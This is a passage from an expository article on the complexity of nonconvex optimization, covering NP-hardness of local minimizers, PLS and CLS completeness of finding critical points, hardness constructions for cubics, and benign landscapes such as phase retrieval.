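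The Hessian of a cubic also changes linearly with $x$, so the points where it has no negative eigenvalue form a convex region, and the polynomial is convex there. For $x^3 - 3x$, this region is $x \ge 0$, which contains the local minimizer at $1$. Every local minimizer lies in this region, so the search can ignore the rest of the space, including critical points where the Hessian has negative eigenvalues. The entry for the search is not simply "polynomial time" because finding a local minimizer is at least as hard as some exact semidefinite feasibility problems, which the standard efficient algorithms solve only approximately.

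### Typical instances

An NP-hardness proof shows that every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some inputs, assuming P ≠ NP, but not that those inputs are common. Ahmadi and Zhang suggest that any efficient heuristic for local minimizers of quadratic programs must fail on a "significant portion" of instances, and cite a 2012 survey by Hemaspaandra and Williams for a formal statement. The known result is only that, unless P = NP, no polynomial in $\ell$ bounds the number of inputs of length $\ell$ on which the heuristic fails. There are $2^\ell$ binary inputs of that length, so the fraction on which it fails could still tend to zero as $\ell$ grows.

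There is also reason to expect the hard case of recognition to be rare. Let $f$ be any function with continuous second derivatives, and add a random linear term $b \cdot x$, where $b$ has a density. Sard's theorem implies that, with probability one, the new function has no critical point where the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. The signs of the eigenvalues then determine whether each critical point is a local minimizer. For example, adding $10^{-6}y$ to $x^2 + y^4$ moves the critical point to $y \approx -0.0063$, where the curvature along $y$ is about $0.0005$. Adding the same term to $x^2 - y^4$ gives a critical point with curvature of about $-0.0005$ along $y$, which is a strict saddle.

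The random term does not answer the original question. The origin is a saddle of the earlier example $\|x\|^4 - 4(a \cdot x)^4$, but adding $b \cdot x$ with $b$ perpendicular to $a$ creates a true local minimizer close to the origin. The curvatures that the random term creates can also be too small for ordinary arithmetic to distinguish from zero. Exact flatness is not always an accident either, since symmetries and surplus neurons produce zero eigenvalues in neural networks, as Anandkumar and Ge note.

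Special structure can remove the difficulty. The graph quartics are easy for any family of graphs whose largest stable set can be found efficiently, including graphs without odd cycles, such as the three-vertex path. For a quadratic function in a fixed number of variables, an algorithm can try every combination of constraints that might hold with equality, because the number of combinations grows only polynomially with the number of constraints.

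Finding a local minimizer can be easier than finding a global one. In the quadratic knapsack problem, the objective is a sum of one-variable quadratics, and the constraints are one linear equation and bounds on each variable. Moré and Vavasis showed that when all the quadratics are concave, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a local minimizer, although finding a global one is NP-hard. *Local minima for indefinite Quadratic Knapsack Problems* (1992) extends their algorithm to objectives that mix concave and convex terms.

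## How hard it is to find a critical point

Because finding a local minimizer is NP-hard, much of the theory of nonconvex optimization is about finding only an approximate critical point, where the gradient is small. Gradient descent always finds one if the objective is bounded below and has a Lipschitz gradient. But the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of digits of accuracy, and there is good evidence that no algorithm avoids this in general. Cubic polynomials meet neither condition, and finding even a very rough approximate critical point of a cubic is NP-hard.

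### The descent guarantee

The two assumptions are that the gradient is $L$-Lipschitz and the objective is bounded below. Let $\Delta$ again be the gap between the objective's starting value and its infimum (greatest lower bound).

A fraction $t$ of the way from $x$ to $y$, the gradient differs from $\nabla f(x)$ by at most $Lt\|y - x\|$. Integrating the slope along the segment therefore gives

$$f(y) \le f(x) + \nabla f(x)^T(y - x) + \frac{L}{2}\|y - x\|^2.$$

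A gradient step of size $1/L$ has $y - x = -\nabla f(x)/L$, so

$$f(y) \le f(x) - \frac{1}{2L}\|\nabla f(x)\|^2.$$

As long as the gradient is longer than $\epsilon$, each step lowers the objective by more than $\epsilon^2/(2L)$. The total drop cannot exceed $\Delta$, so gradient descent reaches an $\epsilon$-approximate critical point within

$$\frac{2L\Delta}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps. The dimension does not appear in this bound.

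With $L = \Delta = 1$, the bound is 20,000 steps for $\epsilon = 0.01$, $2 \times 10^{12}$ for $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $2 \times 10^{20}$ for $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$. At a billion steps per second, the last would take more than 6,000 years. For $\epsilon = 10^{-k}$ the bound is $2 \times 10^{2k}$, so each extra digit of precision multiplies it by 100. The bound is therefore polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ but exponential in the number of digits needed to write $\epsilon$, which is about $k$.

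### Bisection, trapping and lower bounds

In one dimension, bisection is exponentially faster. Suppose the slope at the starting point $a$ is below $-\epsilon$ (the opposite case is a mirror image), and let $b = a + 2\Delta/\epsilon$. The objective can fall by at most $\Delta$, so its average slope from $a$ to $b$ is at least $-\epsilon/2$. Now evaluate the slope at the midpoint $m$:

1. If it lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, then $m$ is an answer.
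2. If it is above $\epsilon$, the slope changes sign between $a$ and $m$, and ordinary bisection finds the change.
3. If it is below $-\epsilon$, at least one half of the interval again has an average slope of at least $-\epsilon/2$. The slope at the left end of that half is below $-\epsilon$, so the search continues there.

An interval of this kind must be longer than $\epsilon/(2L)$, because the slope has to rise by more than $\epsilon/2$ inside it. The search therefore ends after about $\log_2(4L\Delta/\epsilon^2)$ halvings, which is about 70 for $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$. Chewi, Bubeck and Salim proved in 2023 that the logarithmic rate is the best possible. The search needs the third step's comparison of objective values to achieve this rate. A deterministic method that uses only slopes needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ evaluations even in one dimension, as Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026)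 recall in *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness*.

In two dimensions, a trapping argument replaces bisection. Suppose the gradient is longer than $\epsilon$ throughout a bounded region. Along the path of steepest descent from a point $x$ inside it, the objective falls by more than $\epsilon$ per unit of length, so if the path reaches a boundary point $y$, then $f(y) < f(x) - \epsilon\|x - y\|$. If no boundary point is that low, the path never leaves the region. But the objective cannot keep falling at that rate forever there, so the assumption is false and the region must contain an $\epsilon$-approximate critical point. A method can then cut the region in two and repeat the test on the pieces.

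Hollender and Zampetakis (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization*, proved that about $1/\epsilon$ evaluations are enough in the plane, and that no method that only queries points can do better by more than a constant factor. In $d$ dimensions, the boundary of a region has $d-1$ dimensions, so basic trapping needs about $\epsilon^{-(d-1)}$ evaluations. From three dimensions on, its rate is no better than gradient descent's.

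*Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) proves that, in high dimension, any method that learns about $f$ only by querying points needs at least a constant times $L\Delta/\epsilon^2$ queries in the worst case, even if it makes random choices and every query returns all derivatives. Gradient descent is therefore optimal, up to a constant factor, when the only assumptions are the two above. The hard functions have very many variables. For deterministic methods, a bound of $T$ queries requires a function of $1 + 2T$ variables.

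These bounds do not cover an algorithm that reads the formula for $f$.

### Why NP-hardness is unlikely here

Under the two assumptions, an approximate critical point always exists, has a short description and is easy to check. Finding one therefore belongs to TFNP, the class of total search problems. Megiddo and Papadimitriou showed in 1991 that no problem in TFNP is NP-hard unless NP = coNP.

To see why, suppose there were a reduction from 3-SAT. It would convert each logical formula into an objective, and any approximate critical point of that objective into the correct answer, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". The objective for an unsatisfiable formula has an approximate critical point, and anyone given that point could check the gradient, run the conversion and obtain the answer "unsatisfiable". Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short, quick-to-check proof, so NP would equal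 coNP.

This argument does not apply to local minimizers in a polytope. They always exist too, but nobody knows how to check them quickly, and Ahmadi and Zhang proved that finding them is NP-hard.

Hardness for total problems therefore needs other yardsticks. Two classes within TFNP, PLS and CLS, fit critical points.

### Local max-cut and the class PLS

A cut divides the vertices of a graph into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Finding the heaviest cut is NP-hard. The goal in local max-cut is only to find a cut that no single vertex can improve by changing sides. The FLIP algorithm starts from any cut and moves one vertex at a time as long as a move adds weight.

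Take a ring of four vertices in which edges 1–2 and 3–4 have weight 2 and edges 2–3 and 4–1 have weight 3. The cut that separates $\{1,2\}$ from $\{3,4\}$ has weight 6. Moving any vertex adds an edge of weight 2 to the cut and removes one of weight 3, so FLIP stops. The heaviest cut separates $\{1,3\}$ from $\{2,4\}$ and has weight 10.

With whole-number weights, every move adds at least 1, so the number of moves cannot exceed the total weight $W$. As in the descent argument, each step has a minimum gain and the total gain is limited. But this bound is exponential in the number of digits, because a weight with $k$ digits can be close to $10^k$, and for some weights FLIP does take exponentially many steps.

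PLS stands for polynomial local search. Its defining problem has $2^n$ numbered points and two short programs. One program computes a value $V(v)$ for each point $v$, and the other proposes a next point $S(v)$. The task is to find a point whose proposed next point has no lower value. Such a point always exists, since the point with the lowest value qualifies. Following the proposals leads to one, though possibly after $2^n$ steps. A problem is in PLS if it is in TFNP and reduces to this one, and it is PLS-complete if every problem in PLS also reduces to it. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any PLS-complete problem.

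Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that local max-cut is PLS-complete. *Settling the Complexity of Local Max-Cut (Almost) Completely* (Elsässer and Tscheuschner, 2010) showed that it remains PLS-complete even when no vertex has more than five edges. With at most three edges per vertex, FLIP needs only on the order of $n^2$ moves. With four, it must make exponentially many on some graphs, according to *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (2023).

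Adding a little random noise to the edge weights can remove these bad cases, however. *Local max-cut in smoothed polynomial time* (2016) proves that FLIP then finishes in polynomial time with high probability if every pair of vertices has an edge. Elsässer and Tscheuschner have a similar result for graphs in which each vertex has few edges.

Gradient descent fits the PLS pattern, with the objective as the value and the gradient step as the proposal. The one obstacle is that PLS allows only finitely many points, while space is infinite. Cutting space off at some distance would create false solutions at the edge, so Hollender and Zampetakis keep only points whose distance from the start and value are consistent with a descent path.

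### Continuous descent and the class CLS

A PLS problem can send neighboring points to completely unrelated places. Gradient descent is more orderly, because nearby points move to nearby points. In 2011 Daskalakis and Papadimitriou defined the class CLS, for continuous local search, to capture this. Its defining problem has a value function $p$ and an update rule $g$ on a cube, both Lipschitz, and asks for a point $x$ with

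$$p(g(x)) \ge p(x) - \epsilon.$$

Projected gradient descent stays inside a bounded region by moving to the nearest permitted point after each step. The points where it stops are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points, or KKT points, which are the constrained version of critical points. On the cube $[0,1]^n$, a KKT point has $\partial f/\partial x_i = 0$ if $0 < x_i < 1$, $\partial f/\partial x_i \ge 0$ if $x_i = 0$, and $\partial f/\partial x_i \le 0$ if $x_i = 1$. For $f(x) = x$ on $[0,1]$, the point $0$ is a KKT point although the slope there is $1$, because decreasing $f$ further would mean leaving the interval.

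Two unrelated arguments prove that a KKT point exists. One is that the objective has a minimum on the region, and a minimizer is a KKT point. The other is that a projected descent step maps the region continuously into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point, which is a KKT point. PPAD is the class of problems whose solutions exist by arguments of the second kind, and it includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. Finding a KKT point therefore belongs to both PLS and PPAD.

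Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, proved that finding an approximate critical point (a KKT point) is among the hardest problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS, even on the unit square. This also showed that CLS equals the intersection of PPAD and PLS, although researchers had conjectured that CLS was smaller.

Their proof starts from two problems, one complete for PPAD and one complete for PLS. It builds an objective on the square such that every approximate KKT point gives a solution to one of them. Paths along which the objective falls or rises encode the PPAD problem across the square. A critical point is unavoidable where a falling path meets a rising one, so the proof places a labyrinth there that encodes the PLS problem. Finding the critical point then requires solving that problem.

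An efficient algorithm for CLS could take an instance of any PPAD-complete problem and an instance of any PLS-complete problem and always solve at least one of the two, which would be surprising. There is also evidence from cryptography that no such algorithm exists, since CLS is hard if indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, is possible.

### How the tasks compare

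The table gives the complexity of finding approximate solutions when the algorithm receives short programs for the objective and its derivatives, and the accuracy $\epsilon$ written in digits. Every entry holds in two or more dimensions. In one dimension, all four tasks take polynomial time.

| Solution | Whole space | Bounded region with linear constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Critical point, or KKT point | PLS-complete | CLS-complete |
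| Second-order point | PLS-complete | PLS-complete |

In the top row, the constrained task is no harder than the unconstrained one, although constraints are usually expected to make a problem harder. Hollender and Zampetakis proved the entry for the whole space, where descent has no bounded region to map into itself, so the fixed-point argument is not available. They also gave an efficient reduction from the constrained task to the unconstrained one, and showed that there is no efficient reduction in the other direction that uses the objective only by querying it.

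The hard objective is a square tile repeated across the plane. A smooth periodic function has a highest and a lowest point on every tile, and both are critical. The construction puts the lowest point in one small box and the highest in another, each at a solution of a PLS-complete problem, and keeps the gradient nonzero everywhere else.

Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Second-Order Stationary Points* that finding these points on the whole space is also PLS-complete. By this measure, avoiding strict saddles adds no difficulty there. The proof needed a new local search because one that compares only grid neighbors can stop at a strict saddle. In one of their examples, the objective equals $x^2y - xy$ near the origin, which is a strict saddle, but it is $0$ both there and at the four neighboring grid points $(\pm 1, 0)$ and $(0,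 \pm 1)$. Their search therefore also moves along directions of negative curvature.

With constraints, second-order conditions do make the task harder (unless CLS = PLS), and local max-cut gives a direct way to see this. For a graph with whole-number weights $w_{ij}$, minimize

$$q(x) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} w_{ij}\,x_i x_j - \frac{1}{4}\sum_i x_i^2 \quad \text{over } [-1,1]^n.$$

The origin is a critical point, so finding a KKT point of this function is trivial. But wherever a coordinate lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$, the curvature along it is $-\tfrac12$, so every second-order point is a corner of the cube. At a corner, each $x_i = \pm 1$ puts vertex $i$ in one of two groups. The KKT conditions there require

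$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_i x_j \le \frac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The sum is the weight of the edges joining vertex $i$ to its own group, minus the weight of those joining it to the other group. It is a whole number, so it must be at most $0$, which means moving $i$ to the other group adds no weight to the cut. The second-order points are therefore exactly the solutions of local max-cut.

This example uses the boundary, but the boundary is not the cause of the difficulty. In 2026, Kontogiannis and colleagues proved that finding a second-order point on $[0,1]^2$ is PLS-hard even if every approximate KKT point lies in the smaller square $[1/12, 11/12]^2$. (For their upper bound in any dimension, negative curvature counts only along directions that the active constraints leave free. Under the stricter definition that counts every permitted direction, the task is PLS-complete for each fixed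 number of variables.)

Consequently, unless PLS = CLS, no deterministic method with an efficiently computable, continuous update rule can ensure that all its approximate fixed points are second-order points. The objective $(x^2-1)^2$, which has a local maximizer at $0$, illustrates the obstacle. A rule that always moves downhill must move left from points just left of $0$ and right from points just right of it, so a continuous rule must leave $0$ fixed. Perturbed gradient descent avoids this by adding random perturbations.

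### Quadratics with small coefficients

These hardness proofs use elaborate objectives, but quadratics are enough when the number of variables can grow. Fearnley and colleagues later proved that finding a KKT point of a quadratic on the cube $[0,1]^n$ is CLS-complete. *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (2025) reduces this problem to finding local optima of the triplet loss, which machine-learning systems use to place similar items close together.

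The proof for quadratics relied on coefficients of very different sizes, which left open whether small coefficients make the problem easy. Small coefficients do make it easy for bilinear objectives, which have no square terms. Such an objective is linear in each coordinate, so a corner is a KKT point if no switch of a single coordinate between $0$ and $1$ lowers the value. With whole-number coefficients, each improving switch lowers the value by at least $1$, and if the coefficients are also small, only polynomially many such switches are possible.

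Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis (2026), in *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients*, proved that square terms remove this shortcut. The problem stays CLS-complete even when every coefficient is a small whole number. Their idea is to move the precision out of the coefficients and into extra variables. To imitate a tiny term $2^{-k}xy$, they add variables $u_1, \dots, u_m$ with $m = k + 2$ and use

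$$G = x^2 + y^2 + 6yu_m - 6xu_1 + 9u_m^2 + 3\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}(u_{i+1} - 2u_i)^2.$$

For fixed $x$ and $y$, this is strictly convex in $u$, and its only minimizer is

$$u_i = \frac{1}{3}\big(2^{1-i}x - 2^{i-m}y\big).$$

The contribution of $x$ halves at each link toward $u_m$, and that of $y$ halves at each link toward $u_1$. Substituting the minimizer gives $G = 2^{-k}xy$. The slope in $x$ is $2x - 6u_1 = 2^{-k}y$, even though no coefficient of $G$ exceeds a fixed constant.

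### Turning equations into a cubic

Finding a critical point can be harder still for polynomials on the whole space. Ahmadi and Zhang showed that deciding whether a cubic has a critical point is NP-hard. An approximate critical point is enough in practice, but Ahmadi and Hall (2026) showed in *On Approximate Computation of Critical Points* that settling for one does not make the problem easy.

Their two main constructions rest on the same trick. Take any system of quadratic equations $q_1(x) = 0, \dots, q_s(x) = 0$, add a variable $w_j$ for each equation, and let

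$$p(x, w) = \sum_j w_j\, q_j(x).$$

The derivative of this cubic with respect to $w_j$ is $q_j(x)$, so at any critical point $x$ solves the system. Conversely, if $x$ solves the system, then $(x, 0)$ is a critical point. Finding a critical point of a cubic is therefore at least as hard as solving a system of quadratic equations.

The first construction uses the system

$$x_1 = 1, \qquad x_2 = x_1^2 + 1, \qquad x_3 = x_2^2 + 1, \qquad \dots, \qquad x_m = x_{m-1}^2 + 1,$$

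which gives a cubic in $n = 2m$ variables with all coefficients equal to $-1$, $0$ or $1$. The solution begins $1, 2, 5, 26, 677, 458330$, and the number of digits roughly doubles each time. With 100 variables, the last of the 50 numbers has about $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ binary digits, which would fill about 41 terabytes. No polynomial-time algorithm can write down such a point.

Rounding does not help. Ahmadi and Hall prove that every point with rational coordinates and a gradient of length at most $\sqrt{n}/4$ has exponentially many digits. Let $r_{i+1} = x_{i+1} - x_i^2 - 1$ be the error in one equation. Then

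$$x_{i+1} - x_i = \big(x_i - \tfrac12\big)^2 + \tfrac34 + r_{i+1},$$

so the sequence climbs by at least $\tfrac34$ per step unless an error holds it back. Stopping the climb at every step would take errors of about $-\tfrac34$ throughout, and the gradient would then have length about $0.53\sqrt{n}$, which is more than the limit allows. With smaller errors, $x_i$ becomes large after at most three quarters of the steps, and repeated squaring does the rest.

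The constant $\tfrac14$ cannot be raised much. The gradient of a cubic at the origin consists of the coefficients of its linear terms, so if these are all $-1$, $0$ or $1$, its length is at most $\sqrt{n}$. The origin is thus a $\sqrt{n}$-approximate critical point of every such cubic, but finding a point where the gradient is at most a quarter of that length can require an answer that is too long to write down.

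### From cliques to approximate critical points

The second construction shows that the search stays hard when a short answer exists. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another, and deciding whether a graph with $m$ vertices has a clique of size $k$ is NP-complete. Ahmadi and Hall write the question as quadratic equations:

- $\sum_i x_i = 2k - m$,
- $m(x_i^2 - 1) = 0$ for every vertex $i$,
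- $(x_i + 1)(x_j + 1) = 0$ for every two vertices $i$ and $j$ without an edge between them.

The second line makes every $x_i$ equal to $1$ or $-1$. The first line then makes exactly $k$ coordinates equal to $1$, and the third ensures that the corresponding vertices form a clique. For the path with three vertices, where vertices 1 and 3 are the only pair not joined, $k = 2$ has the solutions $(1, 1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1, 1)$. For $k = 3$, all three coordinates would have to be $1$, but then $(x_1 + 1)(x_3 + 1) = 4$, which violates the third line.

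To get hardness of approximation, the equations must fail by a clear margin when there is no clique. Let $g(x)$ be the sum of the squares of all the left sides, after moving $2k - m$ to the left in the first equation. Ahmadi and Hall prove that $g(x) \ge 1$ everywhere if the graph has no clique of size $k$. They show that whenever $g(x) < 1$, the signs of the coordinates of $x$ describe a clique:

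1. The squares $x_i^2$ must be so close to $1$ that $x$ lies within $1/m$ of a vector $s$ with entries $1$ and $-1$.
2. The entries of $s$ then add up to a number less than $2$ away from $2k - m$. The difference is always even, so it is zero, and exactly $k$ entries are $1$.
3. If two of the corresponding vertices had no edge between them, the term $(x_i+1)^2(x_j+1)^2$ would be at least $1$.

The last step is to amplify the margin. The cubic uses $K$ separate copies of the variables $w$, all multiplying the same equations:

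$$p(x, w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(K)}) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{K}\sum_j w_j^{(\ell)}\, q_j(x).$$

If the graph has a clique of size $k$, the cubic has a critical point whose coordinates are all $-1$, $0$ or $1$. If it has no such clique, each copy contributes at least $g(x) \ge 1$ to the squared length of the gradient, so the gradient has length at least $\sqrt{K}$ at every point. An algorithm that found a point with gradient shorter than $\sqrt{K}$ whenever a critical point exists would therefore decide whether the graph has a clique of size $k$.

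How large is $\sqrt{K}$ compared with $\sqrt{n}$? There are at most $m^2$ equations, so if $K = m^{98}$, then $n$ is at most about $m^{100}$ and $\sqrt{K} = m^{49}$ is at least about $n^{0.49}$. Larger powers bring the exponent as close to $\tfrac12$ as desired. The largest coefficient $c$ is only $m$, which a large power $K$ also absorbs. The theorem states that for every fixed $\eta > 0$, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a point with gradient length at most

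$$c\, n^{1/2 - \eta}$$

for every cubic that has a critical point with coordinates $-1$, $0$ and $1$. The origin achieves $c\sqrt{n}$ without any computation. Since $c$ is small, the hardness does not come from coefficients with many digits, as it does in the two-pile puzzle.

Earlier, *Computing Equilibrium Points of Electrostatic Potentials* (2025) proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish cubics in $d$ variables that have a critical point in $[-1,1]^d$ from cubics that have no $1/d^2$-approximate critical point anywhere. Ahmadi and Hall replaced this shrinking tolerance with one that grows with the dimension.

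Their theorem also affects the design of algorithms. Each step of Newton's method moves to a critical point of a quadratic approximation of the objective, which only requires solving linear equations. The most direct extension would use a cubic approximation, but finding a critical point of a cubic is NP-hard in general, even approximately.

Ahmadi and Hall show that even when the cubic is guaranteed to have a critical point, an efficient algorithm for finding one would refute the planted clique conjecture. According to this conjecture, no efficient algorithm can find a clique hidden in a large random graph if the clique is much smaller than the square root of the number of vertices.

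### Hard critical points, easy local minimizers

Finding a local minimizer of a cubic reduces to solving semidefinite programs, even though finding a critical point of a clique cubic is hard. These facts are compatible because the clique cubics have no local minimizers. In a clique cubic, the second derivative with respect to $w_1^{(1)}$ is zero everywhere, and the mixed derivative with respect to $w_1^{(1)}$ and $x_1$ is $1$. A symmetric matrix with a zero on the diagonal and a nonzero entry in the same row has a negative eigenvalue, so every critical point is a strict saddle. An algorithm for local minimizers can therefore correctly report that there are none without determining whether the graph has a clique.

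### Where the descent guarantee breaks down

The descent guarantee gives an approximate critical point within $2L\Delta/\epsilon^2$ steps, but for cubics both $L$ and $\Delta$ are infinite. A cubic has no lower bound, and its Hessian is unbounded, so its gradient is not Lipschitz on the whole space. For example, $x^3 + x$ has slope at least $1$ everywhere, so gradient descent on it diverges to minus infinity.

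Cubics also fall outside the argument against NP-hardness, because a solution need not exist. A guarantee of existence was essential to that argument.

A lower bound alone does not make the problem tractable. Every differentiable function with a lower bound has $\epsilon$-approximate critical points for every $\epsilon > 0$, but they can be very far from the origin. Ahmadi and Hall constructed lower-bounded polynomials of degree six for which it is NP-hard to find an approximate critical point within distance $2^n$ of the origin. The tolerance is again $c\,n^{1/2-\eta}$, and the hardness holds even if the algorithm only has to succeed when there is an exact critical point whose coordinates are all $-1$, $0$ or $1$.

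The construction makes the objective slope steadily downward when the graph has no clique. It contains the terms

$$-g(x)\sum_j u_j + (64z_1 - u_1)^6 + \sum_i (64z_{i+1} - z_i)^6 + z_N^6,$$

along with others that keep the $u_j$ close to one another and each $x_i$ close to $-1$, $0$ or $1$. If $g(x)$ is positive, increasing all the $u_j$ lowers the objective. Each $z_{i+1}$ can follow at $1/64$ of the size of $z_i$, so only the last term, $z_N^6$, eventually stops the fall. By then the $u_j$ are exponentially large. For such a function $\Delta$ is finite but exponentially large, so the descent guarantee could still allow exponentially many steps even if the gradient were Lipschitz.

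One can also measure the error by the distance to an exact critical point instead of the gradient length. If some critical point has every coordinate equal to $-r$, $0$ or $r$, the origin is within $r\sqrt{n}$ of it. Ahmadi and Hall prove that getting within $r\,n^{1/2-\eta}$ of a critical point is NP-hard in general, even for functions that are bounded below.

Objectives with kinks, such as the loss of a ReLU network, also lack a Lipschitz gradient. *On the Hardness of Meaningful Local Guarantees in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Kornowski, Padmanabhan and Shamir, 2024) proves that methods that query such functions point by point can need a number of steps exponential in the dimension to reach even a rough local minimizer. A weaker target is a point where some weighted average of the gradients within distance $\delta$ has length at most $\epsilon$. Finding one takes on the order of $1/(\delta\epsilon^3)$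 gradient evaluations, and *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Kornowski, 2026) proves that essentially no gradient-based method can do better.

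## What a landscape without spurious minimizers does and does not guarantee

The hardness proofs concern worst-case objectives. Many objectives that people minimize in practice have no spurious local minimizers, and researchers call these objectives, or their landscapes, benign. *On the Complexity of Optimization* (Criscitiello, 2025) uses the word in this sense, but some authors also require every saddle to be strict. Local methods provably find a global minimizer of a benign objective in polynomial time if it has strict saddles and numerical margins, but the problem can still be intractable without these conditions.

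### From a local guarantee to a global one

Ma states the positive theorem with three constants $\epsilon_0$, $\tau_0$ and $c$, all positive. Suppose that for every $\epsilon \le \epsilon_0$, every point $x$ with

$$\|\nabla f(x)\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2 f(x)\big) \ge -\tau_0$$

lies within distance $\epsilon^c$ of a global minimizer. Then several methods, including stochastic gradient descent and cubic regularization, get within distance $\delta$ of a global minimizer in time polynomial in $1/\delta$, $1/\tau_0$ and the number of variables.

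For smooth objectives, this follows from the guarantee for perturbed gradient descent. If its tolerance $\epsilon$ is the smallest of $\epsilon_0$, $\delta^{1/c}$ and $\tau_0^2/\rho$, the method returns a point that meets the condition and therefore lies within $\epsilon^c \le \delta$ of a global minimizer. Here $\rho$ is the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian.

The condition excludes both spurious local minimizers and flat saddles, since both have zero gradient and no negative curvature. Ma warns that the common shorthand "all local minima are global" is misleading, because some functions fit it and still have no efficient algorithm. The theorem also does not cover plain gradient descent, which can take exponentially long to pass a chain of strict saddles.

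A stronger condition gives a faster method. Let $f^*$ be the global minimum, and suppose that for some $\mu > 0$

$$\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 \ge \mu\,\big(f(x) - f^*\big) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 \ge \mu\,(f(x) - f^*)$ for all $x$ and some $\mu > 0$, makes every critical point a global minimizer. If the gradient is $L$-Lipschitz, a gradient step of size $1/L$ lowers the objective by at least $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2/(2L)$, so it multiplies the gap $f(x) - f^*$ by at most $1 - \mu/(2L)$. Each extra digit of accuracy therefore takes at most a fixed number of steps. But the condition fails for any objective with a saddle.

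Assumptions about the data can also rule out spurious local minimizers like those Auer and colleagues constructed for a single neuron with squared error. Ma instead assumes random examples, with each target equal to the output of a neuron with fixed weights $w_*$ plus zero-mean noise. With unlimited data and mild conditions on the inputs and activation function, $w_*$ is the only local minimizer. With $n$ examples and $d$ weights, every critical point in a bounded region lies within $\sqrt{d/n}$ of $w_*$, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

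### Phase retrieval with one unknown

Many imaging detectors record the magnitude of a wave but not its phase. Phase retrieval is the problem of reconstructing a signal from such magnitudes. Zhang, Qu and Wright begin with the smallest case, a single unknown complex number $x_0$. The measurements are $y_k = |a_k x_0|$ for known complex numbers $a_k$. An objective that compares squared magnitudes is

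$$\varphi(x) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_k \big(y_k^2 - |a_k x|^2\big)^2 = \frac{A}{4}\big(|x|^2 - |x_0|^2\big)^2, \qquad A = \sum_k |a_k|^4.$$

If $A = |x_0| = 1$ and we treat $x$ as a point in the plane with $r = |x|$, the gradient has length $r\,|r^2 - 1|$. The Hessian has eigenvalue $3r^2 - 1$ in the radial direction and $r^2 - 1$ in the tangential direction.

The critical points are therefore the origin, where both eigenvalues are $-1$, and the circle $r = 1$, where they are $2$ and $0$. Every point on the circle is a global minimizer. These points differ only by a phase, which the measurements cannot determine, so each is a correct answer.

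Ma's condition holds here with $\tau_0 = \tfrac12$ and $c = 1$. If no curvature at $x$ is below $-\tfrac12$, then $r^2 \ge \tfrac12$, so the gradient length $r(r+1)|r-1|$ is at least $1.2\,|r - 1|$. If the gradient length is also at most $\epsilon$, then $x$ is within $\epsilon$ of the circle. With step size $0.1$, gradient descent from $r = 0.01$ takes a little over 40 steps to reach $r = 0.5$. Near the circle, each step multiplies the remaining distance by about $0.8$.

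### What symmetry contributes

The objective $\varphi$ does not change when $x$ is multiplied by a number of absolute value 1. This symmetry makes $\varphi$ nonconvex, because $x_0$ and $-x_0$ are both global minimizers and the point halfway between them is not. The symmetry also explains why the origin is a strict saddle, because the origin is equally far from all the solutions and moving in any direction brings $x$ closer to some of them.

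The same pattern appears with many unknowns. Let the signal $x_0$ be a vector of $n$ real numbers with length 1, and let the measurements be $|a_k \cdot x_0|$ for random Gaussian vectors $a_k$. Only the sign of $x_0$ is lost. As the number of measurements grows, the average of the terms $\frac14\big((a_k \cdot x_0)^2 - (a_k \cdot x)^2\big)^2$ approaches

$$\frac{1}{4}\big(3\|x\|^4 - 2\|x\|^2 - 4(x \cdot x_0)^2 + 3\big), \quad \text{with gradient} \quad (3\|x\|^2 - 1)\,x - 2(x \cdot x_0)\,x_0.$$

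If $x \cdot x_0 \ne 0$, the gradient can vanish only when $x$ is a multiple of $x_0$, which gives the global minimizers $x_0$ and $-x_0$. If $x \cdot x_0 = 0$, the critical points are the origin, where the curvature is negative in every direction, and the vectors of length $1/\sqrt{3}$ perpendicular to $x_0$, where the curvature along $x_0$ is $-2$. So every critical point that is not a global minimizer is equally far from $x_0$ and $-x_0$, and has negative curvature along $x_0$, where moving either way brings $x$ closer to one of them.

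With finitely many measurements, the objective only approximates this average. Zhang, Qu and Wright report that a simple argument rules out spurious minimizers given on the order of $n^2$ measurements. Sharper arguments need about $n\log^3 n$, and a modified objective needs only a constant multiple of $n$.

Symmetry alone does not make a landscape benign. In the plane, a function of $|x|$ with two circular valleys of different depth is rotationally symmetric, but every point at the bottom of the shallower valley is a spurious minimizer. Permuting the neurons of a student network does not change its loss, yet Safran and Shamir found spurious local minimizers in that loss. Zhang, Qu and Wright stress that the benign pattern has been proved only for particular problems under restrictive assumptions.

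### Recovering a low-rank matrix

The best-understood family of benign problems asks for an unknown matrix $M_*$ of low rank. Suppose $M_*$ is a symmetric $n \times n$ matrix with no negative eigenvalue and rank $r_*$. The data are linear measurements $b_i = \langle A_i, M_* \rangle$, where $\langle A, M \rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The standard approach writes the candidate as $XX^T$, where $X$ has $n$ rows and $r \ge r_*$ columns, and minimizes

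$$f(X) = \|\mathcal{A}(XX^T) - b\|^2,$$

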